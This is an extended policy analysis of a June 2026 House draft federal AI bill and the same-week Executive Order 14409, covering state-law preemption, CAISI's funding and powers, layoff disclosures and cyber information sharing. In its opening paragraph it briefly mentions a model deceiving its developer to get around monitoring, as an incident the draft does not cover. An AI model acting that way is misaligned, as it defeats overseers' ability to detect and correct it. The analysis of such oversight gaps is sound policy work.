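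New York's and Illinois's 72-hour incident-reporting rules take effect on January 1, 2027, but CAISI could have taken until June 29 to open its reporting channel. The federal duty to alert law enforcement to the most urgent incidents within 24 hours would have applied throughout. Less urgent incidents might have gone unreported for six months, unless a court decided that the state rules survived for models already in use. Reports of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring could have been delayed longer, because the June draft does not list that as an incident.

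The requirement to publish release reports would have taken effect immediately, but most of the risk information it covers concerns steps taken under a company's federal framework. Until a developer had a framework, it could have published the six basic facts about its model and little about catastrophic risk.

A short transition rule would have closed most of these gaps by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal duty took effect. Section 121 has no such rule, and the ban applies whether or not the federal system is working. If CAISI had licensed no auditors by month 12, states would still have been unable to require audits of development.

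When the ban expires after three years, SB 53 and the other frontier laws should regain their force, because preemption normally makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it. But section 121 also forbids states to "establish" development laws while the ban is in effect. Read literally, this would prevent a state from passing a new law in month 35 to take effect in month 37, although it is hard to see who could successfully sue before the law applied to anyone.

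The ban, the transparency duties and the audit duties each have a separate expiry clause. A later Congress could therefore renew the ban and let the federal duties lapse, leaving developers subject to neither state AI development laws nor those federal duties.

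## The federal standards center and the government's own use of AI

Much of the June draft depends on CAISI. Section 102 would give the center a legal basis, more money and a list of 27 duties.

### A center without a statute

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, FedScoop noted. Because no statute establishes the center, a later secretary could close it without asking Congress. According to MeriTalk, the plan to write the center into law builds on recommendations from the House AI task force that Obernolte co-led, and he announced in January 2026 that he would introduce a bill to do so.

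Part of the draft's text comes from the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill that Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and two other senators introduced in 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. The draft's list of duties starts with verbs like "collaborate" and "conduct", then switches to "supporting" and "developing", probably because the drafters joined two lists without making the verb forms match.

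The center had three heads in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the AP that its staff now had to report informally to a White House office.

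Critics quoted by ABC News feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

Section 102 would have done little to prevent any of this. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The center would not have to publish its own evaluations of models. The director would, however, gain a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

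### What the center would do

CAISI would evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign competitors, compare U.S. and foreign progress, and look for security risks in foreign systems that Americans adopt. The draft doesn't define "foreign competitor", so the phrase could include a French company. It defines "foreign adversary" by reference to a list of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but doesn't use that term in CAISI's list of duties.

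The draft gives CAISI no power to demand a model for testing. CAISI could ask for an auditor's full report and supporting material, but its own tests would still depend on companies' cooperation.

Most of its standards would be voluntary too. They would cover threats such as stolen or altered models, the detection and labeling of AI-generated content, and AI testing methods. CAISI would also have to list occupations that need AI training, study weak points in the computer chip supply, and develop best practices on the quality of scientific data used to train models. Each of these tasks is reasonable, but together they would compete for staff with the audit program, the only job on the list that other parts of the draft depend on.

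### Money and staff

Section 102 would provide the center with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the AP also gives $10 million. Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the center's current funding at $15 million, which understates the proposed increase.

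The AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. With $100 million, CAISI would have more. But this comparison overstates CAISI's advantage, because the British institute does research and testing and doesn't have to license auditors.

The draft would help CAISI compete for experts by letting it hire scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. The ordinary federal scale stops just below $200,000. Leading AI companies can pay far more than either, so CAISI would still have to rely partly on people who want to do public service.

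Suppose each specialist costs $375,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. A hundred of them would cost:

100 × $375,000 = $37.5 million

That would leave $62.5 million for computing power, secure facilities and the staff who handle licenses and reports. Paying 26 specialists would use up the center's current $10 million.

CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large frontier developers, up to the cost of its work under sections 102, 111 and 112. It could spend the fees without waiting for Congress to appropriate them, so they might matter more than the $100 million. If Congress kept providing $10 million, fees could in principle supply the other $90 million. Split equally among six large developers, that would be $15 million each, or 3 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.05 percent for one that takes in $30 billion. The draft does not specify how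 to divide the fees. CAISI would first have to set them by regulation, with public comment, so little of the money would arrive in the months when the center most needed to hire.

On June 25, three weeks after Obernolte released the draft, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve a smaller version of section 102 as a separate bill, his *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

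| | June draft, section 102 | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized funding | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Fees from industry | Yes | No |
| Power to make rules | Yes, for auditors and fees | None |
| Experts on special pay | No limit | 15 |
| Expires after | 3 years | 5 years |

Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on experts. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps exceed the proposed amendments, but that he did not want the figure to endanger the bill. If the chairman and the sponsor both wanted more money and still settled for $20 million, the June draft's $100 million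 was far from secure.

CAISI could probably have done the work by its second year with the full $100 million. With $20 million, it might have been able to test models or supervise auditors, but probably not both.

Once section 102 expired, the Commerce Department could keep CAISI open as it does today, but the special pay, the fees and the director's place in White House discussions would lose their legal basis. Anyone leaving an AI company for the center would have to accept that risk along with the lower salary.

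### Testing partner and regulator

CAISI would be a confidential testing partner for AI companies and also part of the system that polices them. The confidentiality clause in section 102, which bans using companies' information to regulate them, suits only the first role. Almost the same clause in Obernolte's separate bill causes no conflict, because that bill denies the center any regulatory or enforcement power.

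In the June draft, the clause probably does not cover the compulsory reports, because developers and auditors would submit them under sections 111 and 112. The draft also separately exempts audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which would be unnecessary if the clause already covered them.

Information that developers share voluntarily raises a harder problem. Suppose a developer lets CAISI test a new model and hands over internal results showing that the model can help design a dangerous virus. The developer then releases the model in breach of its own framework. The clause would stop the Attorney General from using those results to seek a penalty. It is unclear whether the government could use the same results if it obtained them from the developer's auditor. A developer that expected an investigation might therefore send CAISI its most damaging documents first.

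The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which Title III of the draft would extend, has a similar ban, but with two limits that the draft's ban lacks. The 2015 ban mainly protects companies' "lawful activities", and it lets agencies use the information when they write cybersecurity rules.

Some protection is necessary, because companies would share less if what they told the center could lead to fines. U.S. aviation addresses this by having different agencies collect safety reports and enforce the rules. Pilots can report problems confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before the aviation regulator sees the reports. The draft could have similarly put model testing and auditor oversight in different offices.

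The clause also bars CAISI from publishing a company's information without the company's consent. This rule might not cover results from CAISI's own tests of a publicly available model, but a company could probably block publication of any findings that revealed information it had supplied.

### What the draft asks of federal agencies

The provisions on government use of AI would place duties on CAISI, NIST and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, rather than on the agencies that use AI. No agency would have to test an AI system before adopting it, tell the public about it, or stop using one that failed.

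Section 122 would require the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to report within a year on federal laws and regulations that affect AI innovation, including whether companies of all sizes can compete. The report would also cover energy and infrastructure laws that "unduly burden" AI, and would assess how well agencies are adopting it, with examples of AI improving services or catching fraud. The section's heading, which closely follows the Future of AI Innovation Act, mentions "risks and obstacles", but the required contents cover only the obstacles. GAO could not repeal rules itself, and its recommendations would have to be for increasing "the rate of innovation", so a finding that an agency had adopted a system too quickly would be hard to fit into the report.

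CAISI would produce resources to help agencies evaluate AI systems and hold twice-yearly meetings for agencies and companies to share testing methods. Agencies could ignore the advice, but those with few technical staff could benefit a good deal from it, since they may otherwise have little to rely on except vendors' claims.

Section 123 would have NIST start a pilot program within 180 days to design a standard template for documenting AI models. The template could list a model's name, developer, the developer's place of incorporation, release date, supported languages, terms of service and training data cutoff date. NIST would publish a draft for at least 60 days of comment and add guidelines on measuring performance. Developers would not have to fill in the template. It would mainly help buyers, including agencies, compare products, and several of its items would duplicate what frontier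 developers would have to publish under section 111.

The House Science Committee says it approved the READ AI Models Act, a separate bill with the same purpose, 35–0 at its June markup. The committee describes the bill's resources as voluntary.

The firmer rules for agencies come from the White House. In April 2025 its budget office told agencies to test AI systems and assess their effects before using them for high-impact decisions. A president can withdraw such instructions at any time, and the draft would not write them into law.

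### Penalties for AI-assisted crime

Sections 131 and 132 would raise the fines for fraud, money laundering and impersonating a federal official when the offender uses AI. Maximum prison terms would not change. The table shows the usual maximums for an individual.

| Offense | Existing maximum | Maximum with AI under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | $250,000 and 20 years | $1 million and 20 years |
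| Bank fraud | $1 million and 30 years | $2 million and 30 years |
| Most money laundering | $500,000 or twice the sum involved, and 20 years | $1 million or three times the sum, and 20 years |
| Money laundering in a government sting | $250,000 and 20 years | No change |
| Impersonating a federal official | $250,000 and 3 years | $1 million and 3 years |

Even the higher fines would often make no difference, because federal courts can already fine an offender up to twice the gain or loss from a crime. Someone who stole $5 million by wire fraud can face a $10 million fine today, so a new maximum of $1 million would not increase the possible fine. The new maximum would matter only for frauds of less than $500,000.

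The draft's new provision on AI-assisted fraud could unintentionally lower the maximum penalty in some serious cases. Mail and wire fraud that affects a bank or exploits disaster relief already carries up to 30 years in prison, and the draft would double the maximum fine for it to $2 million, whether or not AI was used. But the new provision sets a maximum of 20 years and $1 million, with no exception for these cases. A defendant who used AI to defraud a bank could argue that the lower maximum applies. A court might well reject that argument, but adding a short exception would settle the question.

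The draft also doesn't say how much AI must contribute to a fraud for the higher fine to apply. "Assistance" could cover both cloning a relative's voice to demand money and correcting the grammar of an ordinary scam email. As AI tools spread through everyday software, most fraud will probably involve some AI, and the higher fine would become the normal one. Congress could target the higher fine better by reserving it for cases in which AI made the deception more convincing or let the offender reach many more victims.

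### Federal pressure on AI platforms over speech

Section 141 would require the commerce secretary to study jawboning, in which officials pressure private companies to change what people can say or read. The secretary would have 180 days to carry out the study and a year from enactment to report to Congress. The report would recommend legislation to help people seek redress, including court orders and damages. Section 141 would not prohibit such pressure or give anyone a right to sue over it.

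The study would cover chatbots, search engines and social media feeds, because the draft defines an AI platform to include any automated system that generates, ranks, recommends or moderates content. The draft also defines jawboning broadly, counting persuasion and efforts to promote lawful speech as well as coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them. The draft's definition would cover a request from Biden officials to remove lawful posts and, arguably, Trump's July 2025 order that agencies buy only language models he considers ideologically neutral.

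Read literally, the definition could even cover CAISI, if the center urged a company to make its model refuse questions that are lawful to answer. The Commerce Department would then be investigating its own staff. The president can also fire the commerce secretary, which makes the department a poor judge of pressure from the current White House. GAO, which would write the report on regulatory obstacles under section 122, would be better placed to write this one too because it works for Congress.

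## Workforce, cybersecurity and research provisions

Titles II to IV fill about two thirds of the June House draft, but only two of their provisions would place new duties on private companies. Employers would have to disclose when AI contributed substantially to a mass layoff, and the largest AI developers would have to give certain software maintainers access to their models. Almost all the other provisions in these titles would require a federal agency to do something or allow it to spend money.

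| Type of provision | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Duties on companies | AI statements in layoff notices; model access for open-source maintainers |
| Continuing work for agencies | Workforce research hub; survey questions; job forecasts; National AI Research Resource |
| Pilots and prizes | Data on moves between occupations; AI testbeds; grand challenges |
| Studies | Aid for displaced workers; security of model weights; liquid cooling for data centers |
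| Grants | AI teaching; scholarships; open-source security |

### When an employer would have to mention AI

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs. Fisher Phillips, in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, calls the draft's change to this law the bill's most concrete new obligation for employers. Under section 251, if AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the notice would have to say so, describe the AI and its use, estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to it, and list any retraining the employer offered beforehand.

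The trigger in section 251 depends on WARN's existing definition of a mass layoff. A mass layoff occurs when an employer cuts within 30 days either at least 500 full-time jobs at one site, or at least 50 that make up at least 33 percent of the full-time staff there. WARN separately defines a plant closing as the shutdown of a site, or of an operating unit within it, that eliminates at least 50 full-time jobs. Employers must also give notice of closings, but section 251 mentions only mass layoffs.

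In each of these examples, the staff work full-time and AI is the main reason for the cuts.

| What happens within 30 days | WARN notice? | AI statement? |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer cuts 90 of 240 jobs at one office, across several departments | Yes (37.5 percent) | Yes |
| The insurer cuts only 70 of the 240 | No (29 percent) | No |
| A bank cuts 400 of 1,500 jobs at its headquarters | No (27 percent, and fewer than 500) | No |
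| A retailer shuts a call center with 200 staff and has a chatbot take the calls | Yes, as a plant closing | No |

The retailer would not have to mention that it had replaced a whole workplace with AI. An employer that eliminated an entire department might also avoid the requirement, because a department can count as an operating unit. This is probably an oversight, and adding the words "or plant closing" would fix it.

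Another bill, H.R. 5761, would cover smaller layoffs. According to Proskauer's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN*, it would drop the percentage test and count any loss of 10 or more jobs at one site within 90 days, or of 250 across a company. The insurer's 70 job cuts and the bank's 400 would both qualify.

The Labor Department would have 300 days to issue guidance on what makes AI a substantial factor, and the duty would begin a year after enactment. The hard cases are companies that cut staff to pay for AI spending or because they expect AI to save labor later. A good-faith statement would satisfy the law, so workers would struggle to challenge a low estimate.

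WARN notices go to workers or their union, the state and the local government. Section 251 doesn't require anyone to send a copy to the Labor Department, so the department would have to assemble a national count from state records.

### Measuring what AI does to jobs

Most of Title II's provisions on jobs, including the layoff statement, come from the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (S. 3339), which Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in December 2025. The bill's provisions, as listed by the office of Sen. Hickenlooper, a Democratic cosponsor, match the draft almost item by item.

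The argument for better data is that experts disagree widely about how AI will affect employment. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* reports that some economists expect only modest effects in the near term, while other economists and several leading AI developers warn of large effects within one to five years.

The draft would set up an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to study these effects and plan for different scenarios. GovAI notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan, had already told the department to create such a hub, so the draft would mainly give the hub a legal basis. The hub would get no new money and would close after four years. The department could separately hire up to 20 AI experts on special terms.

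Five federal surveys, including the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate, would add or improve questions about AI. The Census Bureau would also run a pilot tracking how workers move between at least 15 occupations. The pilot could show, for example, whether people who stopped working as paralegals found better or worse jobs, which a count of paralegals can't show. If the bureau found the pilot impractical or too expensive, it could publish an explanation instead.

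AI companies and employers could volunteer anonymized data on how people use AI at work. The government could use the data only for statistics, not for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. Companies whose figures look good are the most likely to volunteer, so the department would have to develop ways to correct for that bias.

The most ambitious provision, Section 252, would require employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations to give ranges two, four and eight years ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally projects a single number for each occupation, ten years ahead. The new ranges would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so if the forecasters judge their uncertainty well, the actual number should fall inside the range about 60 percent of the time.

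The department would then have to grade each forecast with a proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards forecasters for stating what they really believe. The draft doesn't name a rule. A standard one for this kind of range, on which lower scores are better, is:

score = width of the range + 5 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Suppose one forecaster predicts 300,000 to 340,000 paralegals, another predicts 200,000 to 440,000, and the actual number is 350,000. The first scores 40,000 + (5 × 10,000) = 90,000, and the second scores 240,000. The first forecast has the better (lower) score even though it missed, because the second range was too wide to be of much use.

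Public grading of this kind would be an improvement, but the timetable undermines it for the longest forecasts. The first eight-year forecasts could appear as late as 14 months after enactment, and would then come due just after the ninth anniversary. The duty to grade ends at ten years, so on that schedule the department would never have to grade eight-year forecasts from any later report.

The workforce research and assistance sections would authorize a total of $53.5 million for fiscal 2026 through 2030, just over half of what the draft would authorize for CAISI in a single year.

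### Help for displaced workers, and labor's view

Section 255 would provide $1 million to study a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program for people who lose their jobs to AI. The draft itself contains no new benefit for these workers. The study would draw on trade adjustment assistance, the program for workers who lost jobs to imports, and would cover who should qualify, what help works and what it would cost. Deciding who qualifies may be the hardest part, because an employer that adopts AI often makes many other changes at the same time.

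The draft text gives the department 12 months to arrange this study and two years to publish the results, although the Office of Rep. Trahan says the department must complete it within 12 months. A separate report, due after 18 months, would set out wider options such as wage insurance, changes to unemployment insurance, and benefits that follow workers between jobs. State and local workforce boards that receive federal training money would have to consider the new forecasts when they list occupations in demand, but they could still reach their own conclusions.

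Title II also covers AI education, mostly through National Science Foundation grants for school curricula, scholarships and research at universities outside the top 100 for federal funding. The foundation would designate up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools. These sections authorize no specific sums. They resemble two earlier bills, the NSF AI Education Act and the LIFT AI Act.

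No union appears to have taken a public position on the workforce title. The closest thing to a public debate on it was a Senate subcommittee hearing on S. 3339 in late July 2026. Banks, who chairs the subcommittee, said existing statistics often fail to show which jobs will grow or shrink, according to the Office of Sen. Banks (2026). The head of Indianapolis's workforce board spoke in support of the bill (Clark (2026), in *Written Testimony of Ken Clark*), and the director of a business research center at Indiana University submitted a statement on it (Rogers (2026), in *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers*), but neither represents workers.

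Hickenlooper presented the bill as a way to improve policymaking rather than to regulate AI, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce*, and said he was drafting separate legislation on training. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argued that the June draft would harm workers, had endorsed S. 3339 (MacKenzie, in *ARI Endorses Sen. Banks' AI and Jobs Bill*), so its objections were to other parts of the draft. Workers who have lost their jobs might still object that the title offers little beyond research.

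### Renewing the law on cyber threats

Section 301 would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to 2035. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the law lets the government collect and distribute information about threats, and lets companies share it voluntarily with the government and each other. For example, a bank under attack could send the government the attacking server's address, and other banks could then block it.

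Without legal protection, the bank's lawyers might advise against sharing the information, because its records could contain customers' data and cooperation with rival banks could raise antitrust questions. The law shields companies from lawsuits and regulatory penalties over the information they share, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). It also exempts the information from public records requests and preserves legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. A bank with careless security could still face a lawsuit over the break-in itself, because the law protects only the sharing.

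The draft would update the law to confirm that companies can use AI tools for this work, add flaws in AI systems to the threats they can report, and require outreach to small and rural operators of critical infrastructure. The text probably draws on the WIMWIG Act, a renewal bill. A House committee approved that bill unanimously in September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025).

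The 2015 law lapsed on October 1, 2025. Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, then extended it to September 30 and again to December 11, 2026, its current expiry date. The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he accuses the federal cybersecurity agency of suppressing conservative speech and insists that any long-term renewal include a speech provision. The only related provision in the June draft is a study of federal pressure on AI platforms, which would not limit the agency.

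In November, business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law into the annual defense bill (Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities were among the industries behind the request, which would extend the law's protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Congress could therefore enact the substance of Section 301 without the rest of the draft.

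### Open-source maintainers and model weights

Much commercial software relies on free code that a few volunteers maintain. Section 311 would let the federal cybersecurity agency give maintainers grants for patches and security audits, though it authorizes no specific amount. It would also require large frontier developers to give eligible maintainers access to their models "for cybersecurity purposes", so that maintainers can find flaws before attackers using similar models do.

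The duty covers any large developer's frontier model that the agency's director finds has cybersecurity or software engineering abilities. Nearly every current flagship model would qualify, and a literal reading would also include unreleased models. Developers could impose reasonable controls. The section doesn't require free access, sets no penalty for refusal, and expires after three years.

To be eligible, maintainers must be based in the United States, look after a widely used package that the agency considers critical, and show that they need the help and can use it. The location rule makes the program easier to oversee but leaves out important projects such as curl, a data transfer tool built into billions of devices, whose lead maintainer lives in Sweden. American companies would remain exposed to flaws in such code, so Congress could reasonably let the agency make exceptions for maintainers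 in allied countries.

Section 321 would require GAO to report within a year on whether developers adequately protect the weights of highly capable models and whether open-source maintainers have enough resources. The section would not set a security standard. GAO can generally demand records from agencies but not from private companies, so it would rely on developers' descriptions of their own defenses.

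### Computing power, testbeds and standards

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing power, data and models that few universities could afford. The National Science Foundation has run it as a pilot since 2024. Section 423 would establish it in law, closely following the CREATE AI Act, which Obernolte reintroduced in 2025. It would be open to users from American universities, nonprofits, agencies and startups with fewer than 500 employees. A "significant percentage" of the computing power would have to go to projects on AI safety and security or other topics in the public interest.

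The section authorizes no appropriation for NAIRR, though a federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The draft lets NAIRR accept private donations and charge fees beyond a free tier. Unless Congress funded it separately, NAIRR would rely heavily on technology companies, including some whose models its users want to examine.

The provisions on testbeds, standards, public data and grand challenges largely follow the Future of AI Innovation Act, the 2024 Senate bill that also supplied part of CAISI's mandate. Companies could voluntarily submit AI systems to the testbeds for testing with the help of national laboratories. Testing would prioritize the systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to help with weapons. The program would also have to consider models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the draft's frontier duties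 do not cover. It would last seven years and protect companies' confidential information.

The grand challenges are prize contests. The draft suggests 14 topics, ranging from understanding how AI models produce their outputs to detecting fentanyl at the border, but sets no prize amounts. White House science officials would choose 20 federally funded research datasets to improve for AI training.

The Energy Department and NIST would seek coalitions on standards with like-minded governments and encourage international bodies to adopt American technical standards. China could not join unless the U.S. Trade Representative found that it had kept its World Trade Organization commitments.

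The research security provisions mostly apply existing rules on foreign influence to the draft's programs. One new rule covers fellows, contractors and consultants who work on AI for an agency without being federal employees. Each worker and the agency's head would together have to certify that the worker will not perform work reserved for government officials, and inspectors general would report every year on who pays these workers.

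## The executive order signed the same week

On June 2, 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs federal agencies to prepare for AI-assisted hacking and invites AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The draft is timestamped 9:26 a.m. on June 2, so its drafters had probably not seen the signed order, but they could have read a leaked version that Politico published on May 22.

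### How Mythos changed the administration's approach

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration had favored fast AI development with few safety rules. On April 7, according to Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, Anthropic brought its Mythos model to the administration's attention. Anthropic reported that the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. When Anthropic proposed adding 70 more, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

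OpenAI then announced its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The law firm A&O Shearman credits the two announcements with reshaping the administration's AI policy. The worry, according to a summary from the House Republican Policy Committee, is that such models can find unknown flaws, write working attack code and carry out complex operations with little human input.

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office met twice with companies and trade groups in late April and discussed having the Pentagon test AI systems used by federal, state and local governments. On May 5, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tech Policy Press noted that some officials publicly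 compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines.

Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he said, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The Record attributes the delay to conflict within the administration and to concerns from David Sacks, its former AI adviser. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable changes in the signed version. It cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the text as otherwise nearly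 identical to the leaked draft. The May version had already ruled out an FDA-style license.

### What the order requires and when

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies either 30 or 60 days for almost every task. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, appears often in the order. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is separate from CAISI.

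| Due | Lead agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 | War Department; Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending military and intelligence systems |
| July 2 | CISA | Issue binding security directives to civilian agencies; help states, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools |
| July 2 | Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, confirms them and coordinates repairs |
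| July 2 | White House budget office | Look for existing grant money for AI that detects flaws |
| August 1 | Office of Personnel Management | Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
| August 1 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early access |
| None | Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

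Only the voluntary framework deals directly with the release of new models. It applies to "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify, using the classified test of cyber abilities. The order itself does not define the term.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access. Participation is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance.

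The government can get access to a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and The Record both describe this as access before public release, but partners may receive a model well before the public does. If a company planned to give a model to several banks on October 31 and to the public on December 1, the government's access could start on October 1.

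### The order and the draft compared

| | Executive Order 14409 | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds federal agencies, not companies | Would bind companies if enacted |
| Models covered | Those with cyber abilities above a classified threshold | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, from developers with over $50 million in revenue |
| Testing before release | Up to 30 days of government access, if the developer agrees | No government test; large developers follow their own published plans |
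| Who tests | NSA and other security agencies | Developers and licensed private auditors; CAISI if a developer agrees |
| Secrecy | Test and threshold classified; no duty to publish the framework | Safety plans and release reports public, with redactions; audit reports confidential |
| Penalties for developers | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| State law | No effect | Three-year ban on state laws regulating model development |
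| How to undo it | A president can revoke it at any time | Congress would have to repeal it, though the main parts expire after three years |

The two definitions could cover different models. A small model built for hacking might exceed the NSA's threshold with far less computing power than the draft requires. A very large model that could help design a virus but was poor at hacking would fall under the draft but not the order. The order also handles the danger raised by Mythos better than the draft does, because the NSA can measure a model's hacking ability regardless of who directs the attack, while the draft largely misses cyberattacks directed by people.

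Under the order, the NSA examines individual models before their release. Under the draft, a developer could release a model between its twice-yearly audits without outside testing. But the NSA cannot make a company fix the problems it finds, while under the draft a company that broke its own safety plan could face fines and a court order.

The order is easy to reverse. Biden signed a broader AI order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new order assigns some tasks that resemble those in Biden's and provides no new money. Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

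### CAISI or the security agencies

The order and the draft differ most on who should lead. The order never mentions CAISI. It has the lead agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, when they design the test and the framework. But the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce before deciding that a model qualifies.

The June draft reverses these roles. CAISI would develop the evaluations and consult the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The instruction to consult them during evaluations mistakenly cites a paragraph on international standards instead of the one on evaluations, which leaves part of the arrangement unclear.

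Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows how foreign governments attack networks, and because a public test of hacking ability could help attackers choose their tools. But CAISI's agreements with developers cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the order's assessments might build on CAISI's existing ones. The simplest division would be for the NSA to run the cyber tests and CAISI the others.

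The administration had not settled on that division. Officials were fighting over who should review models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

If Congress had passed the draft, it would have prevailed wherever it conflicted with the executive order, because an executive order can't override a statute. But the draft would not have stopped the NSA from testing models. A large developer could have undergone voluntary cyber tests by both the NSA and CAISI, as well as a compulsory audit that might cover the same abilities.

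Secrecy would have made it hard for these bodies to share results. The draft entitles auditors to a developer's unredacted records, but an auditor without a security clearance could not lawfully see classified NSA findings. An auditor might therefore approve a model's safeguards without knowing that the NSA had found a way around them. The draft also requires CAISI to limit incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know", but does not specify whether that includes staff at other agencies. The sponsors could have fixed both problems by adding rules on clearances and on sharing reports with the NSA and CISA.

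The order's early-access program would also have affected when developers had to publish their release reports. In the example above, if the banks used the model to protect their own systems rather than just to assess it, the draft would have counted that as deployment. The company would then have had to publish its report by October 31, a month before the public launch. Publishing then would have told the public about the model's risks earlier, but also alerted attackers while the banks were still repairing their software.

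Other parts of the draft and the order would have worked well together. Title III of the draft would extend the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and the order's clearinghouse depends on that sharing. The draft would also give some open-source maintainers access to frontier models for security work, while the order tries to arrange similar access for hospitals, banks and utilities.

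### What the order had produced by September

The network-security tasks moved quickly. On June 10, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws first and let them put off minor ones. Its announcement did not mention the order, but Cybersecurity Dive had reported that CISA's acting head said directives on managing vulnerabilities would put the order into effect.

In July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, and said it was already receiving reports of security flaws. It is housed in the Treasury Department, and open-source software providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) noted that the announcement left basic questions open, including how companies would join and how the clearinghouse would protect sensitive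 information.

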